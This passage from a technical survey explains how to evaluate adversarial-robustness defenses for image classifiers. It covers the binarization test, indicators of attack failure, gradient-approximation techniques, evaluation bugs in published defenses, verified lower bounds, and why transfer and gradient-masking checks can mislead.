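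Defenses that reject suspicious inputs need two versions of the test. The attack has to find a planted example that the detector accepts in the regular version, and one that it rejects in the inverted version. An attack that ignores the detector will usually fail the inverted version. One detector's original evaluation scored 0.26 on the regular version and 0.63 on the inverted one. An attack designed to evade the detector scored 0.99 and lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

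Two faulty evaluations passed the binarization test. One was Zhang and Wang's evaluation of feature scattering, whose score AutoAttack later lowered by 24 points. Random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of the modified models in that case, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't make the test harder. In the other evaluation, the attack was sound, but the code gave it the model's predicted label instead of the correct one, so the attack sometimes corrected the model's mistakes on pictures it already misclassified. The binarization test can't detect this error because its modified models classify every clean picture correctly.

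### Indicators of attack failure

A failed test doesn't show what went wrong. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines six measurements that an evaluator can take before, during or after an attack, and gives a remedy for the problem each one detects.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Approximate the gradient of the faulty component |
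| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, at random points very close to the picture | Average over many random changes |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later point that isn't one | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimization | The best loss is still improving at the end of the run | Use more steps or longer ones |
| Transfer failure | The example fools the surrogate but not the target | Attack every component of the defense |
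| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails with no limit on its changes | Change the loss |

Athalye and colleagues, among others, developed the remedies for gradient problems in earlier work. To approximate a gradient, the attacker runs a component such as JPEG compression normally, but computes the gradient as if the component had left the picture unchanged. This gradient is inexact but usually good enough over many steps. If a defense makes random choices, the attacker averages the gradient over many such choices, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

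To measure incomplete optimization, Pintor and colleagues record the best loss found so far, L̂, at each of the *n* steps, and compute

$$D = \frac{\big|\hat{L}^{(n)} - \hat{L}^{(n-10)}\big|}{\max_i \hat{L}^{(i)} - \min_i \hat{L}^{(i)}}$$

The indicator triggers when *D* is at least 1%. If the best loss changed by 3.0 over the whole run and by 0.06 in the last ten steps, *D* is 2%, and the attack probably stopped too early.

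They tested the indicators on 100 pictures per model. Sound evaluations of an undefended network and an adversarially trained one triggered none. The original evaluations of seven other defenses each triggered at least one. An ensemble's accuracy fell from 48% with ten PGD steps to zero with 100. Defensive distillation, an early defense that makes a network extremely confident, fell from 95% to 1% once the attack used its logits. *k*-Winners-Take-All fell from 67% to 9%, and two indicators still triggered on some pictures, so even 9% may be too high.

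Silent success affected the PGD code in four widely used libraries. AutoAttack has a related problem in transfer tests, because it returns the unaltered image when it fails on the surrogate. An evaluator who runs those images against the target is partly measuring clean accuracy.

The unconstrained-attack indicator is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran two versions of APGD with no limit on perturbation size against six well-regarded robust models. The attacks failed on two to five of ten pictures for five models, and on all ten for the sixth. The researchers concluded that the published evaluations were unreliable. That conclusion may be too strong for at least one model, which kept 59.53% accuracy under all four parts of AutoAttack, only three points below its published score. The failures show that APGD can get stuck far from the original picture, but not how many adversarial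 examples it misses within 8/255.

Some evaluation mistakes are coding errors. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) noticed clear signs of gradient masking in the published results for Sabre, a defense accepted at a leading security conference. The cause was a bug in the evaluation, and correcting one line reduced robust accuracy to 0%. Sabre's designers revised the defense three times, and Carlini broke each version with a similarly small change.

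Errors can also make an attack look too strong. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) corrects an earlier report by four of its seven authors, in which a bug had produced perturbations ten times larger than the defense's budget. The corrected attack still lowered accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. An evaluator should measure the size of every successful perturbation before counting it.

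### Proven lower bounds

Attacks only ever give an upper bound on robust accuracy. For some networks, a verification program can supply a lower bound by proving, picture by picture, that no change within the budget alters the label. If *C*(ε) is the share of pictures with such a proof, the true robust accuracy lies between the two:

$$C(\varepsilon) \le R(\varepsilon) \le \min_a R_a(\varepsilon)$$

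One method of proving robustness tracks the range of values that each part of the network can take. Suppose a unit computes 2*a* − *b*, where the attacker can move *a* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this through every layer gives a range for each logit. If the correct logit's lowest value is above every other logit's highest value, this proves that the picture is robust. The ranges are often wider than necessary because they allow combinations of values that no single picture could produce, so failing to prove robustness doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists.

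The gap between the bounds can be very small. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at a budget of 0.3. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so stronger attacks could lower that figure by at most 0.64 points. The robust accuracy published for the network under earlier attacks was 96.38%, which was at least 2.4 points too high.

Exact verification can also measure how close an attack comes to the smallest change that fools a network. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) tested an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one on ten MNIST digits, targeting each of the nine wrong labels, for 90 cases per network and norm. An attack produced a first adversarial example, and a verifier called Reluplex then searched for the one with the smallest change. The verifier ran out of time in some cases, even with small networks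 and only ten digits.

On CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, proofs are much less informative. Zimmermann and colleagues noted in 2022 that defenses with proofs were still less robust than adversarially trained ones, so provable accuracy is far below the accuracy measured under attack. *Auto-ART* also cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verifiers, and such bugs can make a computed lower bound wrong.

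### When the tests disagree

A model can pass a transfer check and still have almost no robustness. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to keep the internal features of different classes far apart. For a picture of class *y* with features *f*, their method adds this term to the usual loss:

$$\|f - w_y\|_2 - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq y}\Big(\|f - w_j\|_2 + \|w_y - w_j\|_2\Big)$$

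Here *w*ⱼ is a learned center for class *j*, and *k* is the number of classes. At several depths in the network, the term pulls each picture's features toward the center of its own class and pushes them away from the other centers. This was meant to keep a small change to a picture from moving its features into another class. But the added distance between classes helps only if small changes don't also move the features further.

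Combined with PGD training, the method kept 46.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box PGD at a budget of 0.03. It kept 88.8% on examples made with VGG-19, an undefended network, and about 72% when the surrogates were adversarially trained. Mustafa and colleagues cited three results as evidence against gradient masking: many-step attacks were stronger than FGSM, white-box attacks were stronger than transferred ones, and accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew. An attack they tried on their own loss term lowered accuracy by only two points.

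Croce and Hein tested the released model at 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Published white-box result | 32.32% |
| Square Attack | 33.91% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 8.16% |
| APGD with targeted DLR | 1.13% |
| FAB | 0.71% |
| AutoAttack, all four parts | 0.28% |

The published figure listed here and the model's clean accuracy of 89.16% don't match the main results in the original paper, so the released model was probably a different version. The retest leaves little reason to trust the 46.7% score, although it doesn't directly measure the model that achieved it.

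The transfer check failed because it compared two weak attacks. The accuracies of 88.8% and 46.7% show which attack was stronger, but both are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. The white-box attack took ten steps of a tenth of the budget, so a pixel value could move only half the width of its permitted range. Using APGD with the same loss cut accuracy from 32.32% to 8.16%, so the gradients were usable and the original attack had used them badly. A gradient-free attack wouldn't have exposed the problem either, since Square Attack was slightly weaker than the published attack. The binarization test did expose it, because the original evaluation was one of the eleven that failed the test.

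Croce and Hein's results also show that this kind of check often misses faulty evaluations. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models they tested at 8/255, nine lost more than 11 points. Square Attack beat the published score on only four of those nine, in three cases by less than two points, and on none of the other 16 models. A gradient-free attack beating a white-box one is therefore strong evidence of a faulty evaluation, but its failure to do so is little evidence that the evaluation is sound.

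Researchers still cite the absence of warning signs as evidence against gradient masking. *Fluently Lying* (2026), which attacks an object detector, argues that its results are inconsistent with masked gradients because white-box attacks work well and transferred examples have almost no effect. It also reports other supporting measurements but leaves the full AutoAttack suite to future work. *MemLoss* (2025) argues that a model's gradients are sound because extra PGD steps and restarts barely lower its accuracy. Feature scattering also passed that check, losing about two points of accuracy between 10 and 100 steps. *MemLoss* also reports AutoAttack results, which are better evidence.

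Even a model with none of the five signs can have misleading gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) shows this with parametric noise injection, a defense that adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network. Its designers had reported none of the signs. On 100 ImageNet classes at 4/255, one version raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, accuracy fell to 44.50%, so the network was less robust with the noise than without it. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list of signs might not cover every case. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the checks, but warn that this addition might not cover every case either.
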